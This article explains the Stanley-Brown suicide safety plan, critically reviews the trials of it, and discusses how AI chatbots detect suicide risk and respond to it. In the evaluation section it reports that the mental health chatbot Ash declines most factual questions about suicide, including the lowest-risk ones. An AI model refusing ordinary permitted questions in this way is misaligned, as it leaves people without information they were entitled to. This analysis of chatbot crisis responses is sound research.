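# The Stanley-Brown safety plan as a model for crisis response in AI chatbots

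## The safety plan and how clinicians use it

The Stanley-Brown Safety Planning Intervention (SPI) is a clinical procedure for people at risk of suicide. A clinician and a patient work together, usually for 20 to 45 minutes, to write a safety plan, which is an ordered list of what the patient can do when suicidal thoughts return. The plan starts with the patient's own warning signs, followed by ways of coping alone, people to turn to, professional help, and ways to make the patient's surroundings safer. Barbara Stanley of Columbia University and Gregory K. Brown of the University of Pennsylvania developed the procedure in the 2000s. According to *Suicide Safety Planning*, a survey of clinicians, safety planning is now perhaps the most widely used intervention for reducing suicide risk, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends it as standard care for people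 at risk.

People also disclose suicidal thoughts to AI chatbots, which usually respond with the number of a crisis line. A safety plan offers more than a number, but it is harder to automate than it looks. The form has fixed headings and the patient uses the finished plan without a clinician in the room, but much of what Stanley and Brown ask the clinician to do isn't written on the form.

### From "assess and refer" to a plan

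Emergency departments traditionally assessed the risk of a suicidal patient who did not need a hospital bed, then referred the patient to outpatient care, which meant waiting for an appointment. Stanley and Brown (2012), in *Safety Planning Intervention*, call this "assess and refer" and collect figures on how often it fails. Between 11 and 50 per cent of people who have attempted suicide refuse outpatient treatment or drop out very quickly. Up to 60 per cent attend for only a week after discharge. Of those who do attend, 38 per cent stop within three months, when the risk of further suicidal behaviour is highest. These figures come from various older studies and the ranges are wide, but by any of them many patients get little beyond the assessment.

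Emergency departments treat other acute problems on the spot, and some had begun to do the same for problem drinkers, with a counselling session of 10 to 15 minutes. Stanley and Brown wanted an equivalent for suicidal patients.

Stanley and Brown took most of the safety plan's contents from cognitive therapy for suicide prevention, which Brown and colleagues had tested in a randomised trial published in 2005. In an interview with Hepburn, *How Safety Planning Intervention Fills a Critical Gap in Suicide Prevention*, Stanley recalled that the plan began as a stopgap in a study comparing antidepressants with psychotherapy for teenagers who had recently attempted suicide. She and Brown needed a way to keep the participants safe until the treatments took effect. When the teenagers left the study, they named the stopgap as one of the things that had helped them most.

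A single session can plausibly do some good because suicidal crises tend to be short, lasting minutes or hours according to Stanley. The underlying depression, debt or loneliness may last for years and need longer treatment, but a person who gets through the peak without acting is in much less danger once it has passed. Other clinicians had written crisis plans on similar reasoning, usually as one part of a continuing therapy. The SPI differed because it could stand alone and made coping by oneself and seeking distraction formal steps of an emergency plan.

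### The six steps

The *Stanley-Brown Safety Plan* (Stanley and Brown, 2008, revised 2021) is a form with little more than headings and blank lines. Clinicians can find guidance on filling it in from the 2012 paper and an earlier manual for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, *Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk* (Stanley and Brown, 2008).

Step 1 is a list of warning signs, which are the thoughts, images, moods, situations or behaviour that come just before a crisis. These help the patient recognise when to take out the plan, ideally before the crisis has fully formed. The clinician's first question in the manual is "How will you know when the safety plan should be used?" Specific answers work better than vague ones because patients can more easily notice that they have stopped answering messages than that they are "doing badly".

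In Step 2 the patient lists things to do alone, such as going for a walk, taking a shower, playing with a pet or doing chores. These activities are mainly meant to distract. They also give the patient some evidence that a suicidal urge can pass without anyone else stepping in, which is why Stanley and Brown put them early in the plan. The clinician then asks how likely the patient would be to do each one in a real crisis and what might get in the way. If the patient still doubts an activity after that, they look for another together.

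Step 3 uses other people and places as a distraction. The patient might call a friend who is good company, or go to a coffee shop or a place of worship, without mentioning the suicidal thoughts. Company can also ease a crisis by giving the patient a sense of belonging. The clinician steers the patient away from places where people drink or use drugs.

Disclosure begins at Step 4, where the patient names relatives or friends they could tell about the crisis and ask for help. Because telling someone is risky, the clinician and patient discuss whether the patient would really call each person and whether the call would help or make matters worse. An entertaining friend from Step 3 may be a poor choice here. Stanley and Brown do not require a name from patients who have nobody they want to tell.

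Step 5 lists professionals and services: the patient's own clinician, someone who answers outside office hours, a 24-hour emergency department, and a crisis line. Patients often hesitate over this step because they fear a call will lead to a hospital stay or a rescue they did not agree to. The clinician is supposed to talk through those fears and write down only the contacts the patient is willing to use.

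The last step makes the patient's surroundings safer by reducing access to lethal means, meaning anything there that the patient could use in a suicide attempt. Stanley and Brown put it last because they expect patients to discuss it more readily once they have seen their other options written down. The sample form in the 2012 paper does not number this step. Patients use the first five steps during a crisis, but this one has to be done beforehand, often with a relative's help.

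### The rule of order

The patient starts at the top of the plan and moves to the next step only if the current one has not eased the crisis. If a walk and some music are enough, nobody else needs to know. Otherwise, the patient seeks company, then tells someone about the crisis, then calls a professional. With each step, the patient gives up more privacy and depends more on somebody else being available.

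There are two exceptions to following the steps in order. A patient who feels at imminent risk and unable to stay safe even for a short time should go straight to an emergency department. A patient who cannot or does not want to use a particular step may skip it, since Stanley and Brown do not want the plan to become another burden. Without the first exception, a person in extreme danger would be expected to try playing the guitar or going to a coffee shop before seeking emergency help. But the patient is the only person there in the moment to decide whether that exception applies.

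### A worked case

The 2012 paper illustrates this with a 28-year-old divorced father of two who came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt. He had cared for his grandfather through his final illness, lost his job because of the absences, and become depressed. His girlfriend was thinking of leaving him, and he attempted suicide after the latest of several arguments with her. He had been drinking that day, after a year sober with the help of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA). Almost immediately after the attempt, he thought of his children, realised that he did not want to die, and went to the hospital. A psychiatry resident, a doctor still in specialist training, discussed the case with a senior colleague. They judged his risk moderately high but not imminent, and sent him home with an appointment to see his own psychiatrist the next day. He was ambivalent about treatment, and the resident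 remained uneasy.

Under "assess and refer" the visit would have ended there. Instead he left with this plan:

| Part of the plan | What he listed |
|---|---|
| Step 1: warning signs | Suicidal thoughts and feeling worthless and hopeless; urges to drink; intense arguing with his girlfriend |
| Step 2: coping alone | Playing the guitar; watching sports on television; working out |
| Step 3: distraction | An AA meeting; a cousin; the local coffee shop |
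| Step 4: people to ask for help | His mother; his AA sponsor |
| Step 5: professionals and services | His psychiatrist, with an emergency number; the local emergency department, with its address; the national crisis line |
| Making the environment safe | Keeping only a small amount of medication at home; keeping no alcohol at home |

The warning signs come from the story he had just told. Many suicidal patients feel hopeless, but the arguments and the urge to drink are specific to him, and he is unlikely to miss an argument. The coping activities are ordinary, and he can start most of them at home within a minute.

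The plan lists AA twice, for different purposes. A meeting puts him among people in a place without alcohol, where he doesn't have to mention suicide, while his sponsor is someone he can tell about it. He feels close to his cousin, but the cousin is listed only as a distraction. His mother is on the list of people to ask for help. His girlfriend, perhaps the first person a stranger would suggest, is on neither list and appears instead among the warning signs.

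The professional contacts include a psychiatrist he already knows, a place he can go in person, and a telephone line that Americans now reach by dialling 988, so he has someone to try at any hour. The two entries on his surroundings address what was in the house on the day of the attempt. He planned to keep one copy of the plan by his bed and another in his wallet. Stanley and Brown do not report whether he used it, so the case illustrates how to write a plan but is not evidence that plans work, which later trials tested.

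### The patient's own words, and no promise

The clinician and patient write the plan together in the patient's words. Stanley and Brown think a list of coping strategies that the clinician writes alone is unlikely to help, because only the patient knows which activities are absorbing enough to distract them from suicidal thoughts. The father's guitar, for example, would be useless to most people. Triggers taken from a textbook don't help either if they mean nothing to the patient. The clinician still makes suggestions when the patient is stuck. The manual recommends sitting side by side with a paper form and leaving the computer until afterwards. If a patient dislikes the name "safety plan", the clinician can call it "Plan B".

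Stanley and Brown also distinguish the plan from the older "no-suicide contract", in which a clinician asks the patient to promise, aloud or in writing, not to attempt suicide and to contact a professional in a crisis. The promise gives the patient little idea of what to do when a crisis comes. Stanley and Brown knew of no randomised trial of these contracts, and the weaker studies had conflicting results. A contract may reassure the clinician while hiding the danger, since a patient who has made the promise can be reluctant to admit that the suicidal thoughts have returned. A chatbot that asks a user to promise to stay safe is using the same kind of contract, and the user may hide suicidal thoughts for the same reason.

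### What the clinician adds

The SPI is designed for use after suicide risk has been detected. The clinician completes a full risk assessment before writing the plan with the patient. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* likewise puts safety planning after somebody has identified the risk. The warning signs at the start of the form help patients who already know they have suicidal thoughts to catch them early. The plan does not help anyone recognise risk in a stranger, which is a separate task.

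The written plan contains only referrals, although the names and telephone numbers in Steps 4 and 5 can also be misread as a transfer of care. A referral tells a person whom to contact and leaves the contact to them. In a warm handoff, the first helper brings in the next one, passes on what matters, and stays until the two have made contact. A patient using the plan has to make the call, and whoever answers may not know they are on the list. Hepburn reports that Stanley tells clinicians to have patients ask people beforehand whether they are willing to be listed, but the patient still makes the call alone.

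The clinic has to arrange any handoff separately from the plan. In the father's case, the resident arranged an appointment for the next day and the hospital kept a copy of the plan in his chart. This falls a little short of a warm handoff, because there is no record in the case of the resident speaking to the psychiatrist. In the main trials, clinicians also telephoned patients after discharge.

A clinician supplies several things that are not on the form, including the appointment and the chart. The most consequential is a judgement of risk, since somebody had to decide that the father could safely go home. That judgement also covers when to make the plan. *Safety Planning Intervention* assumes the patient can talk the crisis over, but *Context, Timing and Individualized Care*, an evaluation drawing on people with suicidal thoughts, their families and service providers, found that people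 in acute crisis can struggle to think clearly enough to take part. In that case, a clinician can wait an hour or treat the emergency first.

Before they write the plan, the patient tells the clinician the story of the last crisis from beginning to end, and the clinician listens for what set it off and what eased it. *Integrating safety planning, problem-solving therapy and peer support for suicide prevention*, which adapts the procedure for adolescents in Malawi, describes this narrative interview as a way for people to see that their risk rises and then falls, and to find their own warning signs in that pattern. Stanley considered the interview indispensable, and told Hepburn "mostly I say don't bother" when speaking of clinicians who treat the plan as another form to fill in.

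When the plan is complete, the clinician asks how likely the patient is to use it, what would stop them, and where they will keep it. If there is time, the patient rehearses aloud how they would use it in a crisis, from finding the sheet to working down the steps. A copy in the medical record lets the next clinician continue with the plan. According to the manual, the clinician and patient should review the plan after each use and revise it as circumstances change.

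Nurses, social workers and family doctors can all learn to use the Safety Planning Intervention (SPI) by reading the manual, attending a training session and practising in role-plays. Stanley and Brown write that, in their clinical experience, the SPI is easier to learn than a comprehensive risk assessment. That is encouraging for anyone who wants software to guide a person through the form, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of assessing risk.

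### Chatbots and the number of people concerned

Suicidal people now use two kinds of chatbot. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, help with nearly any task and were not built for mental health care. Mental health chatbots are offered by companies or health services specifically for psychological support. Someone who opens a mental health chatbot has at least come looking for that support, while someone using a general-purpose chatbot may disclose suicidal thoughts in the middle of a conversation about homework or a broken lease. Users of either kind cannot assume that a clinician has assessed them or is on call.

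The best public figure on suicidal conversations with chatbots covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that this was roughly 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users at the time. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share has held, at least 1.35 million people now have such conversations each week.

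This number is uncertain. Such conversations are rare, so a detector sensitive enough to find most of them also flags some harmless ones, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. People who repeat the figure often drop the word "potential". In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, for example, Bentley, Belli and colleagues write of 1.2 million users who "indicate a suicide plan or intent". Even if half the flags were false, the rest would still represent several hundred thousand people a week using one company's product.

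These users mostly get referrals. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, to the Samaritans in Britain and to an international directory elsewhere. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. It found that recent models encourage contact with other people markedly more often than the GPT-4o generation did. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* sets a higher standard for mental health apps, modelled on the SPI. Besides listing hotlines, an app should let users store their own safety contacts and should offer coping skills.

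When a detection system separate from Claude picks up signs of distress, a banner may offer the user crisis lines and a link to a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* advises users to make the plan when they feel a little steadier, and directs anyone in immediate crisis to a helpline or the emergency services instead. The plan takes about five minutes, compared with the 20 to 45 that Stanley and Brown allow. Koko receives nothing from the conversation with Claude, which protects the user's privacy but also means that someone who has just described their distress to Claude has to start again on a blank form.

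## What trials of safety planning found

Hospitals and clinics adopted the Safety Planning Intervention well before anyone had tested it in a good trial. Most studies in adults have since reported fewer suicide attempts, but in nearly all of them patients got more than a plan. A trained person usually spent time with them, telephoned them afterwards, or both. A chatbot user who fills in a five-minute form alone gets only part of what those studies tested.

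### Emergency departments

The best-known study, by Stanley, Brown and colleagues in 2018, compared 1,640 patients at nine emergency departments of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Five departments offered SPI+, which adds follow-up telephone calls to the SPI, and four gave usual care. According to HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*, project staff first called SPI+ patients within 72 hours of discharge and then weekly, while usual-care patients had the option of a referral to psychiatric care. Over six months, 36 of the 1,186 SPI+ patients (3.0 per cent) engaged in suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of the 454 usual-care patients (5.3 per cent). The 2018 paper reports this as a 45 per cent reduction. SPI+ patients also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

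The study did not randomise patients or departments. Hospitals that agree to try a new programme may differ from others in their staffing, their patients or how carefully they record suicide attempts, and statistical adjustment removes only measured differences. The study also rests on few events. Only 60 patients had one, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.33 to 0.95, so the true reduction in the odds could be as large as two-thirds or as small as 5 per cent. Some later papers wrongly describe the study as randomised, including the review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, which calls it a "landmark randomized controlled trial".

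Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, tested a broader programme called ED-SAFE on 1,376 adults at eight emergency departments. Each department moved from usual care to screening every patient for suicide risk, and then to screening plus an intervention. In the last phase, physicians were supposed to do a second risk assessment, and nurses gave patients a safety plan to complete by themselves. Over the following year, advisers, most of them psychologists with doctorates, made up to seven calls to each patient and up to four to a relative or friend.

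In the year after their visit, 23 per cent of patients in the first phase attempted suicide, 22 per cent in the second and 18 per cent in the third. Screening alone made no visible difference, so making a chatbot better at detecting risk may not be enough to reduce suicide attempts. Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017) gives the number needed to treat as 22, meaning that one fewer patient attempted suicide for every 22 who entered the intervention phase. The total number of attempts fell by about 30 per cent, but that result was only just statistically significant. The phases also ran one after another between 2010 and 2013. Miller and colleagues adjusted for the season and for differences between patients, but without randomisation they couldn't rule out the effects of other changes over those years.

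Many patients seem not to have received the whole intervention. Only 17 had a record of the standard second assessment. Of the 305 who completed a first call, 114 (37 per cent) reported that they had been given a written safety plan at the hospital, though some of the others may have forgotten theirs. But 61 per cent of patients in the intervention phase took at least one call, and half of those took six or more. If most of the patients whom the advisers reached never had a plan, or didn't remember having one, the plan can hardly explain much of the fall in attempts.

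A second study, ED-SAFE 2, replaced the self-administered form with a six-step plan that clinicians wrote with patients. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (2024), each of the eight departments set up a team to find gaps in its care, sent the team to a day of training and had monthly coaching. Safety planning trainers also reviewed the clinicians' plans every month and gave feedback. At baseline, 21 per cent of patients died by suicide or came back for emergency or hospital care because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour within six months. The share was 22 per cent while the departments were introducing the changes and 15.3 per cent once the changes were established.

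Among 2,761 visits that ended with the patient going home, the adjusted odds were 43 per cent lower in the final phase than at baseline. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk* reports a smaller fall of 30 per cent across almost 7,000 records. The published paper describes ED-SAFE 2 as a randomised trial, presumably because chance determined when each department started. The registry entry, *Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation 2 (ED-SAFE-2)*, lists the allocation as non-randomised and the baseline as a retrospective chart review.

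The outcome measure also conflicts with the plan's own instructions. Nearly all the events were return visits, but Step 5 of the safety plan tells a patient in crisis to go to an emergency department if nothing else has helped. A patient who followed the plan exactly could therefore count as a failure, and the measure would miss anyone who stayed at home in danger.

### After release from jail

*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best test of SPI+ so far. The trial randomised 800 people in two jails in Rhode Island and Michigan who had attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. The analysis covers the 655 who were later released into the community. These people were at very high risk. Most (89 per cent) had attempted suicide at some point,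 half of them in the past 30 days, and 85 per cent had a recent problem with alcohol or drugs.

Everyone in the trial received enhanced standard care, which added a year of monitoring and emergency referral to what the jail already offered. For the SPI group, the trial added one planning session in jail with a community mental health clinician, who aimed to call at least four times in the six months after release. In that group, 98 per cent had the session. 86 per cent took at least one call, but only 27 per cent took four or more, and the average was 2.4.

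Weinstock and colleagues counted "suicide events", meaning attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths by suicide. The SPI group averaged 1.82 events per person-year, 42 per cent fewer than the control group's 3.11. It averaged 1.06 attempts per person-year, 55 per cent fewer than the control group's 2.35. Interviewers did not know which group a participant belonged to, and the researchers checked hospital records for all 655 participants. The trial was too small to tell whether SPI+ prevents deaths.

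The averages suggest a benefit spread across the group, but the raw counts look different:

| Suicide events in the year after release | Control group (313 people) | SPI group (342 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146 (46.6%) | 155 (45.3%) |
| One | 59 (18.8%) | 70 (20.5%) |
| Two to nine | 81 (25.9%) | 105 (30.7%) |
| Ten or more | 27 (8.6%) | 12 (3.5%) |

About the same share of each group had no events during the year. The SPI group had slightly more people with one event, and more with two to nine. The large difference was among people with ten or more events. At the control group's rate, about 30 people in the SPI group would have had that many, but only 12 did. Someone with fifteen events adds as much to an average as fifteen people with one each, so a change among a few people can produce most of a 42 per cent difference.

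SPI+ most likely helped people who have repeated crises act on fewer of them, but did little to prevent the first event after release. This is consistent with the finding that the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they went before that event. People with many crises may have benefited because they had more chances to use the plan, learn which steps work and revise it with the clinician on the next call, but the trial did not test this explanation. Nobody could have identified the people in the bottom row on the day they left jail, because they are grouped by what happened later.

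A few extreme cases can also distort the result. Weinstock and colleagues repeated the analysis with the highest counts capped at the 95th percentile and got similar results. The cap limits the effect of one or two enormous counts, but the result still depends on the bottom row, because 6 per cent of all participants had ten or more events and the cap falls among them.

Stanley and Brown, who developed the SPI, checked whether clinicians were delivering it as intended by scoring 33 of 797 sessions (about 4 per cent) on a fidelity scale. The average score was 17.1 out of 22, which the paper calls satisfactory. Stanley and Brown knew what a good session looks like, but they weren't independent raters, and the sample is too small to show whether higher-quality sessions led to better outcomes.

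The trial also included a mediation analysis to investigate why SPI+ worked. This type of analysis measures how much of the treatment effect disappears when the statistical model accounts for an intermediate change, such as an increase in confidence. Weinstock and colleagues treated a drop of 10 per cent or more as meaningful. Suicide-related problem-solving accounted for 9.2 per cent of the effect on events, and a sense of belonging accounted for 5.3 per cent. Accounting for outpatient treatment use made the effect 1.9 per cent larger. Together, the three accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the effect, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

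The problem-solving result fits poorly with the usual account of safety planning, because the questionnaire measures whether people know the strategies in a safety plan and feel able to use them, and a written plan would be expected to improve both. The treatment result fits just as poorly with the idea that the calls work by getting people to appointments. Questionnaires every few months may miss what someone does in a ten-minute crisis. Still, about nine-tenths of the effect in the best trial has not yet been explained.

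### Pooled results in adults and in young people

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety plans and similar crisis plans for adults, with 3,536 participants. The risk of suicidal behaviour was 43 per cent lower with a plan than with usual treatment (relative risk 0.57, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). The six studies included the Veterans Affairs comparison and the first ED-SAFE study, so the pooled result does not independently confirm their findings. The three studies that measured suicidal ideation showed no significant effect on it. Nuij and colleagues suggest that safety planning may change what people do in a crisis without changing how often they think about suicide.

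The 43 per cent reduction is probably too high. Four of the six studies had a high risk of bias, and the small studies found much larger effects than the big ones, which is often a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. When Nuij and colleagues corrected for this, the reduction shrank to 29 per cent, which was still statistically significant and is the safer number to quote.

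House (2022), a psychiatrist, objected in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* that even this was "too sanguine". His main complaint was about the outcome, because only one of the six studies made clear how it had handled self-harm with an ambiguous motive. If researchers count only acts with suicidal intent, someone has to judge the intent, and that judgement can be biased. House thought safety planning had more common-sense appeal than the evidence justified. In their *Authors’ reply*, Nuij and colleagues accepted that the issue was important but kept their conclusion because safety planning aims to prevent suicide attempts, not self-harm in general. House's point carries less weight against the jail trial, which used the Columbia scale's definitions and raters who did not know which group participants were in.

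There is much less evidence for young people. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found ten studies with 1,002 participants, whose average age was 15, and could pool five of them. They reported no reduction in suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, attempts or returns to hospital, and concluded that safety planning does not reduce these in adolescents in crisis, in contrast to adults.

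That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The relative risk for attempts was 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 8.88. The studies were too small to tell whether a plan prevents nearly nine in ten attempts, multiplies them almost ninefold, or has an effect somewhere in between. Albaum and colleagues call the ideation result non-significant, although the interval they print, 0.01 to 0.21, excludes zero. An effect of that size would be slight in any case. Some of the comparison groups also received parts of a safety plan, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

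*Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts*, a 2026 study of adolescents in outpatient emergency care, found that how parents perceived the safety plan was associated with reductions in self-injury but not with any change in suicidal ideation. This resembles the adult pattern, in which behaviour changes more readily than thoughts, although the association cannot show that the plan caused the reductions.

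### The plan, the helper and the calls

None of these studies can show what the written plan does by itself, because the patients who got a plan also got other things:

| Study | Who completed the plan | What else patients received |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs comparison | Clinician and patient | Calls within 72 hours, then weekly |
| ED-SAFE (Miller and colleagues) | Patient alone, on a form from a nurse | Screening, and up to seven calls over a year |
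| ED-SAFE 2 | Clinician and patient | Screening, and care from a department with new teams, training and coaching |
| Jail trial (Weinstock and colleagues) | Clinician and patient | Up to eight calls over six months, with monitoring and emergency referral |

The trials tested safety plans together with other support, so it is hard to isolate the plan's effect. If a trained person, a written plan and a series of calls together reduce suicide attempts by a third, the plan might account for all, some or none of the reduction. ED-SAFE 2 comes closest to an exception, since its main addition was a plan written with a clinician, not a programme of calls. But the plan came with a reorganisation of the whole department, and outcomes did not improve until the last phase.

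The review of adolescent studies by Albaum and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of the safety plan, even though it set out to examine safety planning as a "standalone" treatment. Its narrower definition excluded longer treatments such as a course of cognitive therapy, but several of the included interventions came with family therapy sessions, telephone calls or an app.

Albaum and colleagues describe a study in which 142 adolescents in hospital all made a safety plan, and some then received six follow-up calls while the rest received one. The group with more calls appeared to do better, which suggests that calls help beyond the plan itself. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review of the broader literature, similarly finds that safety planning seems to work better as part of a larger programme than alone, but it does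 not estimate how much better.

The helper matters too, but may not have to be a clinician. *Feasibility of Peer-Delivered Suicide Safety Planning in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports a pilot trial in which some patients wrote their plan with a trained peer and others with a clinician. The plans written with peers were of higher quality, and those patients made fewer repeat visits to the emergency department over the next three months. This is encouraging for moving the work away from clinicians, but a pilot isn't conclusive, and the peers were still people helping the patient in person.

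One completed trial could help show whether the SPI works without a long series of calls, though it could not separate the effect of the written plan from that of the clinician who helps to write it. *A randomized, controlled trial of the safety planning intervention* describes the design. Patients received either the SPI or information about risk factors and warning signs, and researchers assessed them after one, three and six months, with suicidal behaviour as the main outcome. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists the trial (NCT03227991) as completed, with a start date of September 2017 and 422 participants, all of whom had recently attempted suicide. According to a copy of the registration in Veeva's *Safety Planning Intervention to Reduce Short Term Risk*, the trial was run because the SPI was spreading widely without a randomised trial to establish whether it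 worked. The design paper describes the analyses as pending, and no results appear to have been published since.

In the SPARC trial, by contrast, everyone receives the SPI, and the trial compares follow-up by telephone with follow-up by text message. It can therefore show which kind of contact works better after a plan, but not what the plan contributes. It is unclear whether SPARC has reported its outcomes. Weinstock and colleagues, including Brown, cite no results from either trial in their November 2025 survey of the evidence. O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues (2022) ran *SAFETEL*, a Scottish pilot of safety planning with telephone follow-up, to test whether such a trial was feasible and acceptable, not whether the intervention reduces suicide attempts.

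### What carries over to a chatbot

The 45 per cent figure from the Veterans Affairs comparison and the 42 per cent figure from the jail trial are for safety plans that came with a clinician and telephone calls, so a company whose chatbot only gives users a plan cannot claim them. In the main trials, the closest equivalent to a chatbot's plan is the self-administered sheet in ED-SAFE, but too few patients remembered receiving it for the study to show much about its value.

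No trial has shown that the plan alone is useless, and a list of workable distractions and telephone numbers very likely helps some people through a bad hour. A reasonable guess is that the plan alone helps adults, but less than in the trials. How much less depends partly on whether a good conversation with a chatbot can replace some of what the trained helper does, which these studies did not test.

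The participants also differed from chatbot users. Health or jail staff had already come into contact with them, and researchers had confirmed that they were at risk. ED-SAFE excluded people without a permanent home or a reliable telephone, and the jail trial excluded those without a telephone or a contact who could help researchers find them. ED-SAFE participants also had a backup that an anonymous user who closes a chat window lacks. If an interviewer detected risk during a follow-up assessment, the participant was connected to a crisis line at once, even in the comparison groups.

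Developers have no good evidence that safety planning works for users under 18. The adult results may apply to adolescents, but the adolescent studies are too small to show this. Most of those studies also involved parents, who may not know that their child is talking to a chatbot.

If SPI+ mainly helped people with repeated crises, a chatbot's safety plan should remain available after the chat ends so that the user can return to it in later crises. Because safety planning has not reliably reduced suicidal ideation, a user's report of feeling less suicidal at the end of a conversation is weak evidence that the plan will work. The outcome that matters is what the user does in the next crisis, and a company would need to follow users for months to learn it.

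Such a study would have to be large. By the standard calculation, a randomised trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in suicidal behaviour from a chatbot's plan, assuming that 5.3 per cent of the comparison group engaged in such behaviour within six months, as in the Veterans Affairs study. The jail trial randomised 800 people in all. The largest chatbot companies have many times more at-risk users than the larger trial would require, but they would also need consent, a way to find out what happened to people after they left the chat, and a plan for those in danger during the study.

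## Recognising suicide risk in a conversation

A chatbot has no clinic staff to identify suicidal users before planning begins, so it has to recognise them from what they type. It also has to judge how serious each user's risk is. Someone who is miserable but not suicidal needs a sympathetic conversation, and a safety plan might alarm them. The SPI suits someone who has suicidal thoughts but can stay safe for now, while someone at imminent risk needs emergency care first.

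Even clinicians find it hard to tell who is at imminent risk, as the resident's unease about sending the divorced father home showed.

### The Columbia scale

Clinicians and researchers often grade suicidal ideation with the Columbia scale (C-SSRS), which has five levels:

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing themselves, with no method, intent or plan |
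| 3 | Thoughts that include a possible method, with no intent to act |
| 4 | Some intent to act, without a specific plan |
| 5 | Intent to act and a specific plan |

Level 1 is passive ideation, and levels 2 to 5 are active. A separate part of the scale records behaviour, such as past attempts and preparations for an attempt. In the short screening version, the interviewer asks everyone about the first two levels and about behaviour, and asks about levels 3 to 5 only if the person has had active thoughts. Software can follow that sequence easily, but it is harder for a chatbot to decide when to start asking and where on the scale to place a remark the user makes unprompted.

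Levels 1 to 3 roughly match the group that the SPI suits, while people at levels 4 and 5 need an urgent check on whether they can stay safe. The match is only rough because the scale grades how far suicidal thoughts have progressed, not how soon the person might act. Someone at level 3 who has been drinking after an argument may be in more danger that night than their level indicates.

Researchers also use the scale to test chatbots. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), clinicians wrote 15 opening messages for simulated users: five at level 1, five at level 2 and five at level 4 or 5. None were at level 3, where a person has thought of a method but does not intend to use it. This omission matters because a safety plan could greatly help someone at that level.

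### Matching the reply to the risk

*Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, changed its replies as risk rose. The researchers used 60 short vignettes, 20 each for distress without suicidal thoughts, suicidal ideation without a plan, and imminent risk. They entered each vignette in a new chat and coded the replies for seven elements, including empathy, coping skills and crisis contacts.

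Gemini consistently escalated at the highest level of risk. Keskin reports in *Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection* that 60 per cent of its replies to ordinary distress suggested ways of coping, but none did at the two higher levels. Leaving out these suggestions makes sense when someone is in immediate danger. But a person with suicidal thoughts and no plan then misses the coping strategies that the SPI would offer at Step 2 and gets mostly sympathy and a crisis number, which is close to the old "assess and refer" approach.

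Gemini also missed a vignette in which the person had been wondering about death, but not how or when it would happen. It replied with a long passage on the biology of dying and cultural beliefs about death. With one miss in 20 vignettes, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 per cent. The study was a small pilot, and Keskin did not measure whether independent coders would have agreed on how to code the replies.

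In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared three GPT-5 models with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They asked each one 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians in an earlier study had rated the questions by risk, from requests for national statistics up to requests for dangerous information. The GPT-5 models always answered the lowest-risk questions directly and almost never answered the highest-risk ones, except for one that GPT-5.1 usually answered. They differed most on questions in the second-highest risk group, which GPT-5 answered directly 34 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 79 per cent.

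Ash gave almost no direct answers to the two most dangerous groups of questions, but it also answered only 5 per cent of the safest ones. It seems to avoid most factual questions about suicide whatever their risk, although Stamatis and colleagues describe it as adjusting better to risk. When a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, which is the more important case for safety planning, Ash answered 93 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for each GPT-5 model.

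### Four places to detect risk

A service can look for suicide risk using the chatbot itself, a separate classifier, a second model that judges the whole conversation, and human reviewers. Stamatis and colleagues describe all four in their work on Ash.

The chatbot can draw on the earlier conversation. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and degrees of urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. However, the chatbot also has to respond to the user's request, which can cause it to miss signs of risk.

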